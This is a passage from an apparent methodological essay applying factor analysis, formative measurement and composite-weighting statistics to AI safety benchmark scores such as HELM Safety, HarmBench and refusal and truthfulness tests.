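In real panels, estimates become unreliable well before φ reaches zero. Suppose the true loadings of benchmarks 1, 2 and 3 are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.7. If φ is 0.5, r₂₃ is 0.21, and observing 0.20 instead would only move the estimate of λ₁ from 0.80 to 0.82. If φ is 0.05, r₂₃ is 0.021, and underestimating it by the same 0.01 gives λ₁² = 1.22, which is impossible for a standardised score. With 100 systems, the typical error in a correlation this small is about 0.10, ten times larger. Reducing that error to 0.002 would take about 250,000 systems.

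This is empirical underidentification. The model has a unique solution in principle, but the data lie so close to the exception that the estimates are nearly worthless. *Fitting Empirically Under-Identified Models* (2023) illustrates the problem using simulated data with progressively smaller factor covariances, and notes that it can also occur in more complex models. Typical symptoms are negative residual variances, very large standard errors and loadings that change completely from one panel to the next.

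The best remedy is to add a third benchmark for each factor. If that is not possible, the analyst can assume that the two loadings in each pair are equal. In this example, both bias loadings would then be 0.69, the square root of 0.48. Both values would be wrong, and if the factors are uncorrelated, the analyst could not detect the error from the correlations.

### Rotation

The many equally good solutions of an exploratory factor analysis come from a different kind of freedom. For any invertible table of numbers T,

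Λη = (ΛT)(T⁻¹η)

The analyst can therefore replace the loadings Λ with ΛT and the factors η with T⁻¹η without changing any predicted score. The table shows this for three refusal benchmarks and three honesty benchmarks, with two uncorrelated factors rotated by 45 degrees.

| Benchmarks | Factor A | Factor B | Rotated factor A | Rotated factor B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.8 | 0 | 0.57 | −0.57 |
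| Honesty | 0 | 0.8 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both solutions predict correlations of 0.64 within each group and zero between groups. An analyst would name the original factors refusal and honesty. One rotated factor looks like general safety because all six benchmarks load equally on it, even though refusal and honesty are uncorrelated in these data. The other looks like a tendency to be honest rather than to refuse.

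Setting the variance of each factor to 1 doesn't remove this freedom. Peeters (2026) states in *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* that a model with m factors needs at least m² − m further restrictions, which is two for two factors and twenty for five. In exploratory work, the rotation rule supplies these restrictions. Most rules would choose the original factors here because their loadings are either large or zero, but that pattern isn't evidence that systems have the corresponding traits. In confirmatory work, the analyst supplies the restrictions by setting some loadings to zero in advance, so the names of the factors are only as well justified as those zeros.

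### Structures that fit equally well

Two models may make the same predictions even when each is identified. This happens with the second-order and correlated-factors models when there are only three groups of benchmarks. For example, if the factors for refusal, bias and honesty correlate at 0.42, 0.48 and 0.56, second-order loadings of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 give those same correlations. With three benchmarks per factor, both models have 24 degrees of freedom and the same chi-square.

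None of those 24 degrees of freedom tests the general factor, as Jorgensen (2020) explained in *identification in second-order model*, an online discussion among lavaan users. They test whether the nine benchmarks group into three factors as claimed, so a good fit is no evidence that a general factor lies above the three. The analyst could make the general factor testable by adding an assumption, for example that all three second-order loadings are equal, which would require the three factors to be equally correlated with one another.

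Even with four factors, a correlated-factor model and a second-order model may fit almost equally well. *Development and initial psychometric evaluation of the LA-Mental Health Scale* (2026) compared the two on questionnaire answers from 308 working adults. The correlated-factor model had a CFI of 0.923 and an RMSEA of 0.077, while the second-order model had the same CFI and an RMSEA of 0.076. A bifactor model fit better, with a CFI of 0.951 and an RMSEA of 0.063.

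The bifactor model often fits better than the second-order model. The second-order model fixes the ratio of general to narrower loadings within each group, which imposes six restrictions when there are three groups of three benchmarks. Any violation of these restrictions makes the bifactor model fit better by comparison. *The Bifactor Model Fits Better Than the Higher-Order Model* (Cucina and Byle, 2017) compared the two on 58 datasets of human mental test scores from about 1.7 million people. The bifactor model fitted better in more than 90 per cent of comparisons, with a median gain in CFI of 0.076.

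Fit measures may favour the bifactor model even when it is wrong. In simulations by Grant Morgan and colleagues that Cucina and Byle review, the second-order model was true, yet the usual measures favoured the bifactor model in 64 to 72 per cent of samples of 200 and in 66 to 83 per cent of samples of 800. Cucina and Byle reply that their own figure is higher than this bias would produce. But small unmodelled connections between tests also favour the bifactor model, and if most real test batteries contain some, pooling many datasets won't cancel the error. To address this, Yang and colleagues suggest selecting indicators with few such connections before comparing the models.

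The bifactor model can have an identification problem when analysts relate its factors to an outside measure. Suppose nine benchmarks all have loadings of 0.6 on the general factor and 0.5 on their narrower factor, and each correlates at 0.24 with some measure of safe behaviour after release. The general factor might correlate with that measure at 0.4 and the narrower factors at zero, since 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Or the general factor might be uncorrelated with the measure and each narrower factor might correlate with it at 0.48, since 0.5 × 0.48 = 0.24. *Bifactor Models for Predicting Criteria by General and Specific Factors* describes this problem, which arises when indicators do not differ in their loadings. The bifactor model is identified without the outside measure, so an analyst who checked only that model would miss the problem.

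### Positive correlations without a general factor

Factor models attribute correlations to a common cause, but psychologists who study human intelligence have proposed at least two mechanisms that produce the same correlations without one.

Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, proposed in 1916, assumes that a mental test draws on many small, unrelated elements, and that two tests correlate because they happen to use some of the same ones. If three benchmarks draw at random on 81, 64 and 49 per cent of a very large pool of equally important elements, the expected correlation between any two is the square root of the product of their shares. This gives 0.72, 0.63 and 0.56, the same correlations from which the previous section calculated loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on "readiness to refuse". Adding more benchmarks of this kind would not show whether the correlations come from shared elements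 or a single latent variable, because a one-factor model would fit those benchmarks too.

Critics of the sampling theory, notably Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck, objected that some very narrow tests load highly on the general factor, even though such tests should draw on few elements. They added that some seemingly unrelated tests correlate strongly, while obviously related ones correlate only modestly. In *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence*, van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017) doubt that these findings are robust and consider some overlap between tests inevitable.

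The second mechanism is mutualism, in which abilities start out unrelated and help one another grow. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, borrowed the equation from models of ecosystems:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

Here xᵢ is the level of ability i, aᵢ is its growth rate and Kᵢ is the limit it would reach alone. Mᵢⱼ is the help it gets from ability j, and the sum runs over all the other abilities. They simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each, drew all the limits independently and set every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. The final abilities correlated at about 0.5, and a one-factor model fitted them well.

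When growth stops, dxᵢ/dt is zero, so xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼ. With these numbers, each ability is then proportional to its own limit plus 0.2 times the sum of all 16 limits. Because every ability includes that sum, the abilities correlate at 0.51. The sum behaves like a general factor in the statistics, but it isn't a single property. One person may have a high sum because of good memory and another because of good language skills.

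In the simplest case, mutualism with equal interactions and a one-factor model with equal loadings imply exactly the same covariances. Similarly, Kruis and Maris (2016), in *Three representations of the Ising model*, prove that a model of pass/fail data has three mathematically equivalent forms, each with a different explanation of the correlations. Other versions of mutualism make distinct predictions. For example, if abilities are arranged in a circle and each helps only its neighbours, no factor model is equivalent.

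Riet van Bork and colleagues, quoted in *Investigating the Dimensionality of Early Numeracy*, go further and argue that any dataset with only positive correlations will support a general factor model. This is true in the loose sense that an analyst can always extract a first factor with positive loadings throughout. But it is too strong for a strict one-factor model, which cannot reproduce the correlations among the four refusal benchmarks even though all of them are positive. Analysts can use fit to rule out structures that predict the wrong correlations, but not to choose among a common cause, overlapping elements and mutual help when all three predict the same ones.

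Other evidence can sometimes separate them. *A statistical test to reject the structural interpretation of a latent factor* (2020) argues that researchers should test a factor's causal role instead of inferring it from good fit. One approach uses a variable from outside the suite, such as a change in training. If the change affects three benchmarks only through a factor with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, its correlations with them should be in the ratio 9 to 8 to 7. If it affects the third benchmark far more than the other two, it cannot be acting only through the factor.

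An experiment would be more informative still. A developer could train a system on one narrow skill and retest it on every benchmark. Under the sampling theory, scores should rise on benchmarks that use that skill. Under mutualism, the gain should spread to other abilities as training continues. If there is a common cause and the training doesn't change it, the other scores shouldn't change either. But the training might also change the common cause.

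### Factor scores

Even if the analyst has the right model and knows every loading exactly, the benchmark scores don't fully determine each system's position on the factor. A one-factor model of three benchmarks has four unobserved variables (the factor and three residuals), but each system has only three scores.

Let ρ² be the share of the factor's variance that the indicators determine, and give the factor a variance of 1. Peeters shows how to construct alternative factors that satisfy the model perfectly. Each is the regression score, η̂, plus an arbitrary part that is unrelated to the indicators and has variance 1 − ρ². Adding that part gives one valid set of scores, and subtracting it gives another. The two sets share the variance ρ² of the regression score but have opposite arbitrary parts, so their correlation is

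ρ² − (1 − ρ²) = 2ρ² − 1

Louis Guttman proposed this as an index of indeterminacy in 1955. For a single factor with uncorrelated residuals, ρ² = S / (1 + S), where S is the sum of λ²/(1 − λ²) over the indicators. The last column of the table shows how many indicators with a loading of 0.5 are needed to reach each value.

| ρ² | Lowest correlation between two valid sets of scores | Indicators needed with loadings of 0.5 |
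|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 27 |
| 0.75 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 3 |

The three refusal benchmarks with loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 have a ρ² of 0.875, so any two valid sets of factor scores correlate at 0.75 or more. If all three loadings were 0.5, two uncorrelated variables could each correlate at exactly 0.5 with every benchmark, and either could serve as the factor. One might be readiness to refuse and the other familiarity with the style of the prompts. The loadings would be the same for both, so the analyst could not use them to decide which name is right.

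Statisticians disagree about how much this indeterminacy matters. David Bartholomew argued that it is ordinary uncertainty about an unobserved quantity, and that a probability distribution for each system's score describes it completely. *Intervention and Identifiability in Latent Variable Modelling* adopts that view if the model specifies a distribution for the factor in advance and has enough suitable indicators. Peeters replies that the distribution describes the indeterminacy without removing it. For ranking systems, both positions lead to much the same advice, which is to report the standard error, √(1 − ρ²). This is 0.35 for the refusal benchmarks and 0.71 when ρ² is 0.5. The positions differ more over what a factor means, because reporting a standard error around a score assumes that there is one true variable to estimate.

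Both sides agree that a larger panel would not help. Only more or better indicators raise ρ², and only if they depend on the same factor.

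## Whether safety causes the scores or is made up of them

Analysts call indicators reflective when they depend on a common factor. The models so far have treated benchmark scores this way, with arrows running from "readiness to refuse" to the scores. For safety as a whole, drawing the arrows the other way is at least as natural. A system is then safe because it refuses harmful requests, tells the truth and resists manipulation. Analysts call such indicators formative because they make up the construct.

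Reflective: yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ

Formative: η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ

In the formative equation, each γ (gamma) is the contribution of one indicator, and ζ covers anything else that determines the construct.

Readings from three thermometers in a room are reflective indicators of its temperature. They should agree, and losing one reduces precision somewhat but doesn't change what the other two measure. Family members' earnings are formative indicators of family income, which is their sum. One person's earnings need not correlate with another's, and leaving someone out gives a different quantity. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) explains that formative indicators may have positive, negative or zero correlations with one another.

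Whether safety causes the scores or is made up of them affects which statistics are relevant. Streiner (2003) calls a set of reflective items a scale and a set of items that define the construct an index. Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of reliability that rises with the average correlation among items, is appropriate only for scales. A low alpha would count against a scale of refusal benchmarks but not against an index.

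### The Apgar score

Medical staff give newborns an Apgar score one minute and five minutes after birth. They rate skin colour, pulse, response to stimulation, muscle activity and breathing, each from 0 to 2, and add the ratings. For most full-term babies, a five-minute total of 7 or more is reassuring and a total of 3 or less is low.

Suppose one baby gets ratings of 1, 2, 1, 0 and 2 on the five signs, and another gets 1, 1, 2, 1 and 1. Both score 6. The first has limp muscles but breathes strongly, while the second has a slow pulse and weak breathing. Staff can tell from the total that both babies need watching, but not what is wrong with either.

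Virginia Apgar, the anaesthetist who devised the score, thought colour the least satisfactory sign because observers often disagreed about it. In a reflective scale, that would be a good reason to drop it. But *The Apgar score and race* (Jackson, 2025) points out that colour lags behind pulse and breathing. A baby with poor colour and good breathing is therefore probably recovering, and the score would lose that information without colour.

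A shortage of oxygen can affect several of the signs in a newborn's Apgar score at once, so the signs may well correlate. That correlation doesn't make the total a measurement of oxygen shortage, although many people have read it as one. In 1986 the American Academy of Pediatrics criticised doctors for treating a low score as a diagnosis and using it to predict neurological damage. One later study used low scores, together with mothers' smoking, to explain criminal behaviour.

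Jackson still considers the score useful for directing attention to babies who need help and for comparing methods of care. In Apgar's early data, babies born by caesarean section averaged 8.0 if the mother had a spinal anaesthetic and 5.0 if she had a general one. The score also predicts infant deaths better than blood tests for oxygen do, so an index can predict well without measuring any single condition.

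### Causal indicators, composite indicators and covariates

The word "formative" covers two different cases. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) separates them and distinguishes both from covariates, which can appear in the same equation. The examples in the table apply the paper's definitions to safety.

| Type of variable | Relation to the construct | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
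| Effect (reflective) indicator | The construct influences it | One of several similar refusal benchmarks |
| Causal indicator | It fits the definition of the construct and influences it, but does not fully determine it | Resistance to manipulation, as one influence on how safe a system is in use |
| Composite indicator | It is one part of a weighted sum, and the sum has no remainder | BBQ in the HELM Safety average |
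| Covariate | It lies outside the definition, but omitting it would bias the estimates | The system's size |

The coefficient of a causal indicator is an empirical claim about how much the construct would change if the indicator changed. A composite indicator's coefficient is only a weight, which an analyst can choose for convenience. The indicators in a composite don't need to share a concept.

Bollen and Bauldry illustrate the difference with survey answers from 483 Americans about their health. Two questions asked people to rate their health and their satisfaction with it. Three others asked whether they had recently been ill enough to see a doctor, whether they had been in hospital or disabled in the past year, and whether they had been so in the four years before that. Bollen and Bauldry classify the questions by imagining a change in the construct, which here is how healthy people feel.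 Someone who starts to feel less healthy will give lower ratings, but that change can't have caused a hospital stay three years earlier. A hospital stay can, however, change how healthy someone feels.

The data are consistent with this reasoning. The two ratings correlate at 0.56, while the two hospital questions correlate at −0.23. A model with five effect indicators fits badly, with a CFI of 0.82 and an RMSEA of 0.16. Treating the three questions about events as causal indicators brings the CFI to 1.00 and the RMSEA to zero, although the fit worsens somewhat when the model also includes age, sex and race. Bollen and Bauldry caution that another arrangement might fit equally well, and that no statistical test can determine the direction of causation between the indicators and the latent variable.

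### Why a formative construct needs measured effects

Suppose safety in use has three causal indicators: readiness to refuse, truthfulness and resistance to manipulation. If the data contain only those three scores, we cannot estimate the indicators' weights. Safety is unobserved and affects nothing in the data, so every set of weights fits equally well.

Now add one measured effect, y₁, such as how rarely a system causes harm after release. Giving safety the same units as y₁ means that y₁ = η + ε₁, and substituting the formative equation for η gives

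y₁ = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + γ₃x₃ + (ζ + ε₁)

The analyst can estimate the three weights because this is an ordinary regression. But ζ and ε₁ appear only as a sum, so the analyst can't tell how much of the unexplained variation is safety that the indicators missed and how much is error in y₁.

A second effect, perhaps a rating by independent inspectors, solves this if its error is unrelated to the first effect's error. Suppose the regression weights are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 for y₁ and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.15 for y₂. The weights for y₂ are half those for y₁, so y₂ has a loading of 0.5. If the parts of y₁ and y₂ that the indicators don't explain have a covariance of 0.1, the variance of ζ is 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.2. The model can now also be tested, because it requires the two sets of weights to be proportional. If the weights for y₂ were 0.2, 0.3 and 0, they would not be proportional to those for y₁, and the three indicators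 could not be acting through a single construct.

HELM Safety includes no measured effect of this kind, so its makers can't work out from the scores alone how much each benchmark should count towards a formative construct. They have to choose the weights themselves.

### Objections to formative measurement

If a composite's weights are chosen to predict an outcome, choosing a different outcome may change them. Keith Markus and Denny Borsboom give the example of socioeconomic status, which one researcher might weight to predict life expectancy and another to predict happiness. Both would call the result "status", though the two composites might have little in common. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* describes a related problem in a model with two outcomes, prosociality and depression. The model estimates status as whatever those outcomes share, which may not be what the researcher means by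 status. A safety composite weighted to predict leaks of private data could also be quite different from one weighted to predict false medical advice.

Kenneth Bollen replies that a true causal indicator should keep the same weight whichever outcome the analyst uses, apart from sampling error and changes of scale. If the weights shift by more than that, the model is wrong. This is a good test when several outcomes are available, but it doesn't defend composites. Bollen and Bauldry accept that a composite's weights may change with the outcome.

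Jeffrey Edwards objects that formative constructs mix different things, and compares them to a survey question that asks about several aspects of a product but allows only one answer. The two main components of total cholesterol, for example, have different effects on heart disease, so the effect of raising the total depends on which component rises. Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2015), in *Calling Models With Causal Indicators “Measurement Models” Implies More Than They Can*, object even to the name "measurement model". Lack of sleep, for instance, causes tiredness, but counting the hours someone has missed does not measure how tired they are.

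Bollen and Adamantios Diamantopoulos answered seven common criticisms of formative measurement in 2017. They hold that a construct exists independently of its indicators, so it is no less real for having causal ones. Theory has to establish which way the influence runs. They add that the meaning of a reflective factor can also shift with the other variables in the model. That is true, but a weakness both approaches share doesn't favour either. *Intelligence IS Cognitive Flexibility* cites their defence in arguing that intelligence researchers have neglected formative models. Guyon (2018), in *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, lists Bollen and Diamantopoulos as exceptions among authors who mostly reject formative measurement.

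*Formative Constructs as Tailored Aggregates* (Larroulet Philippi, 2026) offers a compromise in which a composite summarises how well several properties predict one stated outcome. Its weights should then change with the outcome, and its parts are comparable because each is weighted by its predictive value. But the composite is no longer a candidate cause of anything. A safety score of this kind would need a name such as "expected rate of data leaks", and a buyer worried about something else would need another score.

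### The cost of choosing wrongly

Rhemtulla, van Bork and Borsboom (2020), in *Worse Than Measurement Error*, examined what happens when an analyst fits a latent variable to a construct that is really a composite. In the simplest case, the composite is the plain sum of p standardised components without measurement error. Every pair of components correlates at c, and each component correlates equally with some outcome. The factor model then multiplies the composite's true correlation with the outcome by

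√[(1 + (p − 1)c) / (pc)]

Suppose safety is made up of refusal, truthfulness and resistance to manipulation, which correlate at 0.1 with one another and at 0.3 with safe behaviour after release. Their sum correlates with safe behaviour at 0.47, but a factor model estimates the correlation at 0.95, twice the true figure. The model treats the 10 per cent of variance that the components share as the construct and the other 90 per cent as error, then corrects for that error although there is none. Because the components all correlate equally with one another and equally with safe behaviour, the model fits perfectly and the analyst gets no warning of the overestimate.

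Measurement error has a much smaller effect here. If each component had a reliability of 0.8, the plain sum would correlate with safe behaviour at 0.43 instead of 0.47, and the factor model would still give 0.95. Rhemtulla and colleagues also compared the two approaches across 20,000 sets of simulated conditions. The factor model's estimates changed depending on whether it included a cause of the construct, an outcome or both, while the composite's estimates stayed the same.

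The opposite mistake is to average the indicators of a real latent variable. The average includes their residuals, which weaken its correlations with other variables. If three benchmarks each have a loading of 0.5 and the latent variable correlates at 0.5 with an outcome, their average correlates with the outcome at only 0.35. With the loadings of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 from the refusal example, the correlation is 0.46.

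Both errors are small when the indicators correlate strongly, so the choice of model matters most when they correlate weakly, as different kinds of safety benchmark often do. At c = 0.5, the factor model would inflate the correlation of a three-part composite by about 15 per cent.

### Testing a composite inside the model

Until recently, analysts usually had to calculate a composite first and then enter it in a structural equation model as a single observed variable. The model then had no information about the parts, so it couldn't test whether adding them up was reasonable. In *Structural Equation Modeling with Latent Variables and Composites*, Schamberger, Schuberth and colleagues (2025) present a method that allows latent variables and composites in the same model, and they have added it to lavaan. A latent variable has to explain the correlations among its indicators, but a composite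 doesn't restrict the correlations among its parts, so it can only be tested through its relations with other variables.

*The Sum Score Model* (Schuberth, Schamberger and colleagues, 2025) provides such a test for equally weighted sums. Three scores, for example, contain more information than their total, and the model keeps the remaining information in two extra variables that describe how the total is divided among the parts. If the sum is an adequate summary, those extra variables should be unrelated to everything else in the model. Schuberth and colleagues call this full transmission. For a safety score, it would mean that two systems with the same total have the same expected rate of harm, whichever benchmarks they did well on.

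A plain sum achieves full transmission only if every part has the same effect on a given outcome. In the earlier example, refusal, truthfulness and resistance to manipulation had weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3 for harm after release, so a plain sum would not achieve full transmission, though a weighted sum could. In a constructed example from Schuberth and colleagues, three parts have effects of 0.326, 0.619 and 0.186 on an outcome. The sum score has an effect of 0.325, which is nearly right for the first part but about half the true value for the second. An analyst who entered only the total into the model would get the same 0.325 and no sign that the parts' effects differ.

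With a single outcome, an analyst can always rescale the parts until the sum passes the test, so the test is demanding only with two or more outcomes. An analyst may also have good reasons to use a sum that fails, and can drop the model's requirement that the sum transmit all of the parts' effects on the outcomes.

### Refusal, truthfulness and prompt injection

Bollen and Bauldry's thought experiment gives a different answer for safety as a whole than for its parts. If a developer makes a system more likely to refuse, its scores on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench should both rise, so it makes sense to treat them as reflective indicators of refusal. The same goes for several tests of truthfulness, or several tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or email for the system to follow. But a system can get better at ignoring hidden instructions without becoming more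 truthful, and most people would still call it safer.

This suggests a mixed model, with a latent variable for each property and a composite above them. Schuberth and colleagues' method can handle something close to this, because it can correct each part for measurement error before adding them up. The analyst has to supply the reliabilities, which repeated runs of the benchmarks could help estimate.

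A formative reading fits what people want from a safety score. A hospital that buys a system needs it to give accurate information and to protect patients' records from attackers. Success at one doesn't make failure at the other acceptable, whether or not the two correlate. Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones can also both be part of safety even though scores on them are negatively correlated, which would be hard to explain if both were supposed to reflect one trait. On this reading, the weights represent priorities, as when Artificial Analysis gives refusals more weight than helpful answers.

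A formative score can still hide an important weakness. Avila and colleagues describe a cancellation effect, in which high and low scores offset each other. A system that scores 0.9 for refusal, 0.9 for truthfulness and 0.3 for resistance to prompt injection has the same average as one that scores 0.7 on all three. The hospital might reasonably refuse to buy the first system at any price because of its low resistance to prompt injection.

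The case for a reflective reading is that training a system might give it a general disposition to avoid harm, which would affect how it answers requests, reports facts and treats hidden instructions. The benchmarks would then sample the disposition's effects, and a high score would be a reason to expect good behaviour in situations nobody has tested. A formative index gives no such reason, since it covers only what its makers put in. Anyone who uses a composite to judge unforeseen risks is therefore relying on something like the reflective reading. Correlations between benchmarks are not enough to justify that reading, because general capability could produce them too. Better evidence would be a change in training aimed at the disposition that improved all three behaviours, including on new tests.

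Safety may neither cause the scores nor be made up of them. *What Kind of Thing Is Your Construct*, by Brauer, Day and Graham, uses the term "measurement fiction" for a label attached to correlated phenomena that have no unified cause. If that describes safety, a model can summarise the correlations without measuring anything.

### What a realist is committed to

In Borsboom's realist account, a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. A realist about a latent safety trait therefore believes that systems had the trait before anyone tested them, and that changing it would change their scores. On this view, each system also has a true value on the trait, even where the scores don't determine that value. An instrumentalist treats the latent variable as a way to summarise and predict scores, and can use it without believing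 any of this.

When a developer trains a system on HarmBench prompts and its score rises, a realist asks whether the system's disposition changed or only its answers to those prompts, while an instrumentalist asks whether the score still predicts behaviour on other requests. Both would run new tests. If the score predicted the results well, the instrumentalist would be satisfied, but the realist could still be wrong about why it did.

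Bollen and Diamantopoulos are realists about constructs with causal indicators, so realism isn't limited to reflective models. Using a composite such as the HELM Safety average doesn't require realism, because the composite exists as soon as someone calculates it.

Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, considers realism hard to defend for language models. Researchers have traced some narrow behaviours, such as addition or references to the Golden Gate Bridge, to internal mechanisms, but he finds the evidence for broad capabilities fragmentary. He prefers Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's 1955 approach, which defines a construct by its expected relations to other constructs and to observations. Borsboom objects that few psychological terms have enough known relations to pin down their meaning. Freiesleben replies that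 researchers can run many more tests on an AI system than on a person, so they can build a much richer network of relations. The extra tests help only if researchers specify beforehand how the constructs should relate, and he recommends designing the network before the benchmarks.

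## How averaging correlated indicators distorts a score

A composite safety score is usually an average, whether its makers think of safety as a cause of the test scores or as their sum. If a composite averages five tests, a 0.10 rise on any one of them raises it by 0.02 when the other scores stay the same. In that sense each test counts for a fifth, as readers tend to assume. But people mostly use composites to compare systems, and one test may account for far more of the differences between systems than another.

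Aggregation bias is a systematic gap between what readers think a composite score measures and what it actually measures, caused by how its makers combined the parts. Correlated tests can produce this gap when the score counts the same thing several times, when the tests cancel one another out, or when a general factor dominates the sum. Random error in the tests adds to the problem.

### Double counting

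Write the composite as S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where each x is a test score and each w is its nominal weight. Its variance is

Var(S) = Σ wᵢ²Var(xᵢ) + Σ wᵢwⱼCov(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where the second sum runs over every pair of different tests, in both orders. Standardising the tests makes every Var(xᵢ) equal to 1 but leaves the covariances unequal. As Beauducel and Kock (2026) explain in *Purely analytic composites*, a test that correlates positively with many others therefore contributes more to the composite than its nominal weight suggests. The effective weight of a test measures that contribution:

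effective weight = wᵢCov(xᵢ, S) / Var(S)

Effective weights always add up to 1 because the covariances in their numerators add up to the covariance of S with itself, which is its variance.

Each of the five benchmarks in the HELM Safety table has a nominal weight of 20 per cent. For the six systems in the table, however, HarmBench has an effective weight of 82 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for SimpleSafetyTests, 5 for BBQ, 4 for AnthropicRedTeam and less than 1 for XSTest. Most of the difference between nominal and effective weights comes from the much wider spread of HarmBench scores, and standardising would remove that part.

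Correlations can cause a large gap even after standardising. Suppose a composite averages five standardised scores. Three are from refusal tests that correlate at 0.8 with one another. The fourth measures how often a system answers harmless requests, and it correlates at −0.7 with each refusal test, within the range Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found for OR-Bench-Hard. The fifth is from a truthfulness test that is uncorrelated with the others.

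The sum of the five scores has the same effective weights as their average and is easier to work with. Its variance is 5 + 2 × (3 × 0.8 − 3 × 0.7) = 5.6.

| Test | Nominal weight | Covariance with the sum | Effective weight | Correlation with the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each refusal test | 20% | 1 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.9 | 34% | 0.80 |
| Answering harmless requests | 20% | 1 − 3 × 0.7 = −1.1 | −20% | −0.46 |
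| Truthfulness | 20% | 1 | 18% | 0.42 |

The refusal tests together account for about 102 per cent of the composite's variance. The figure exceeds 100 because the harmless-request test has a negative effective weight. Without that test, the refusal tests would account for 89 per cent and truthfulness for 11 per cent, even though truthfulness would have a nominal weight of one quarter.

The distortion depends on what share of the suite the repeated tests make up. For *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) collected developers' published scores for 354 configurations of AI systems on 148 benchmarks, then duplicated some benchmarks along with their scores. The duplicates moved a configuration by 1.95 places on average when all benchmarks had equal weight, and by 0.63 when benchmarks with similar descriptions shared their weight. A shift of two places out of 354 is small, but a few duplicates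 among 148 benchmarks have less effect than three refusal tests among five.

### Cancellation

The harmless-request test has a positive weight in the five-test composite, yet systems that answer more harmless requests tend to get lower composite scores. A system that improved on that test alone would still get a higher composite score. But in this panel, higher scores on that test usually come with lower scores on the three refusal tests, which pull the composite down.

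Suppose a developer makes a system more cautious, so that each of the three refusal scores rises by one standard deviation and the harmless-request score falls by one. The average rises by (3 − 1) / 5 = 0.4, which is a large gain because the composite's standard deviation is 0.47. The composite's maker presumably included the harmless-request test to discourage excessive caution, but the three refusal scores together have more weight in the average.

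Merging the three refusal tests into one standardised score doesn't solve the problem, because the merged score correlates at −0.75 with the harmless-request test. In an average of the merged score and the other two tests, the refusal and harmless-request scores largely cancel each other out. Each has an effective weight of 17 per cent, compared with 67 per cent for truthfulness, so the composite mainly measures truthfulness.

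No choice of positive weights can avoid this conflict. For a composite of two standardised scores with correlation r, Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, prove that the weaker of its correlations with the two scores can be at most

√[(1 + r) / 2]

and that equal weights reach this limit. If r is −0.7, the limit is 0.39, so a composite that tracks one of the scores more closely than that must track the other less closely. If r is 0.8, the limit is 0.95 and the composite can represent both well.

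Whether two benchmarks offset each other in an average also depends on which systems are compared. Sha and Zhao found a correlation of −0.64 between MATH, a mathematics benchmark, and MuSR, a reasoning benchmark, among 188 well-known systems. Across all 4,576 systems on the same leaderboard, the correlation was about +0.5. They attribute the reversal largely to size, since bigger systems generally do better on both. A composite may therefore work well for choosing between a small system and a large one, but badly for choosing between two of similar size.

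### A dominant general factor

Even when tests are only weakly correlated, what they share can account for most of the variance in their average. If general capability accounts for 16 per cent of the variance on each of several safety benchmarks (a loading of 0.4), and the benchmarks have nothing else in common, it accounts for 49 per cent of the variance in an average of five benchmarks, 66 per cent for ten and 79 per cent for twenty.

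This happens because the capability parts of the scores rise and fall together, while the other parts are unrelated and partly cancel out. With n benchmarks, capability contributes (0.4n)² to the variance of their sum, which grows with the square of n. The other parts contribute 0.84n, which grows only in proportion to n. Makers often add different kinds of test to broaden a safety composite, but if capability affects all of them, this also brings the composite closer to a measure of capability.

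In a bifactor model, the share of a sum's variance that comes from the general factor has a name, omega-hierarchical (ωₕ). Omega (ω), often called omega total, also counts the narrower factors:

ωₕ = (Σgᵢ)² / Var(S)

ω = [(Σgᵢ)² + Σₖ(Σsᵢ)²] / Var(S)

As before, g and s are a test's general and narrower loadings. The sum over k adds each group's contribution, calculated from the tests in that group.

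If six tests are split into two groups of three, and each test has a general loading of 0.6 and a group loading of 0.6, then each has a residual variance of 1 − 0.36 − 0.36 = 0.28.

| Source | Calculation | Variance | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| General factor | (6 × 0.6)² | 12.96 | 61% |
| Two group factors | 2 × (3 × 0.6)² | 6.48 | 31% |
| Residuals | 6 × 0.28 | 1.68 | 8% |
| Total | | 21.12 | 100% |

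So ω is 0.92 and ωₕ is 0.61. If the residuals are pure noise, the sum is 92 per cent reliable, so repeating the tests would rank systems in much the same way. But the general factor accounts for only 61 per cent of the sum's variance. Cronbach's alpha for these tests is 0.86, and it doesn't separate the general factor from the group factors either. Adding more tests to the same two groups would remove almost all the noise, but ωₕ could never exceed 0.67, because the variance from the group factors would grow along with the variance from the general factor.

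In *Reliability Estimation in Multidimensional Scales*, Trizano-Hermosilla, Gálvez-Nieto and colleagues (2021) tested the usual reliability coefficients on simulated data with a bifactor structure, covering 486 combinations of loadings, sample size and test length. On average, omega total overstated the reliability of the general factor by 0.15 and alpha overstated it by 0.13, while ωₕ understated it by 0.04. For a school climate questionnaire answered by 1,868 Chilean students, omega total was 0.91 and ωₕ was 0.79. Anyone who reports "omega" for a composite score should therefore specify whether it is omega total or ωₕ.

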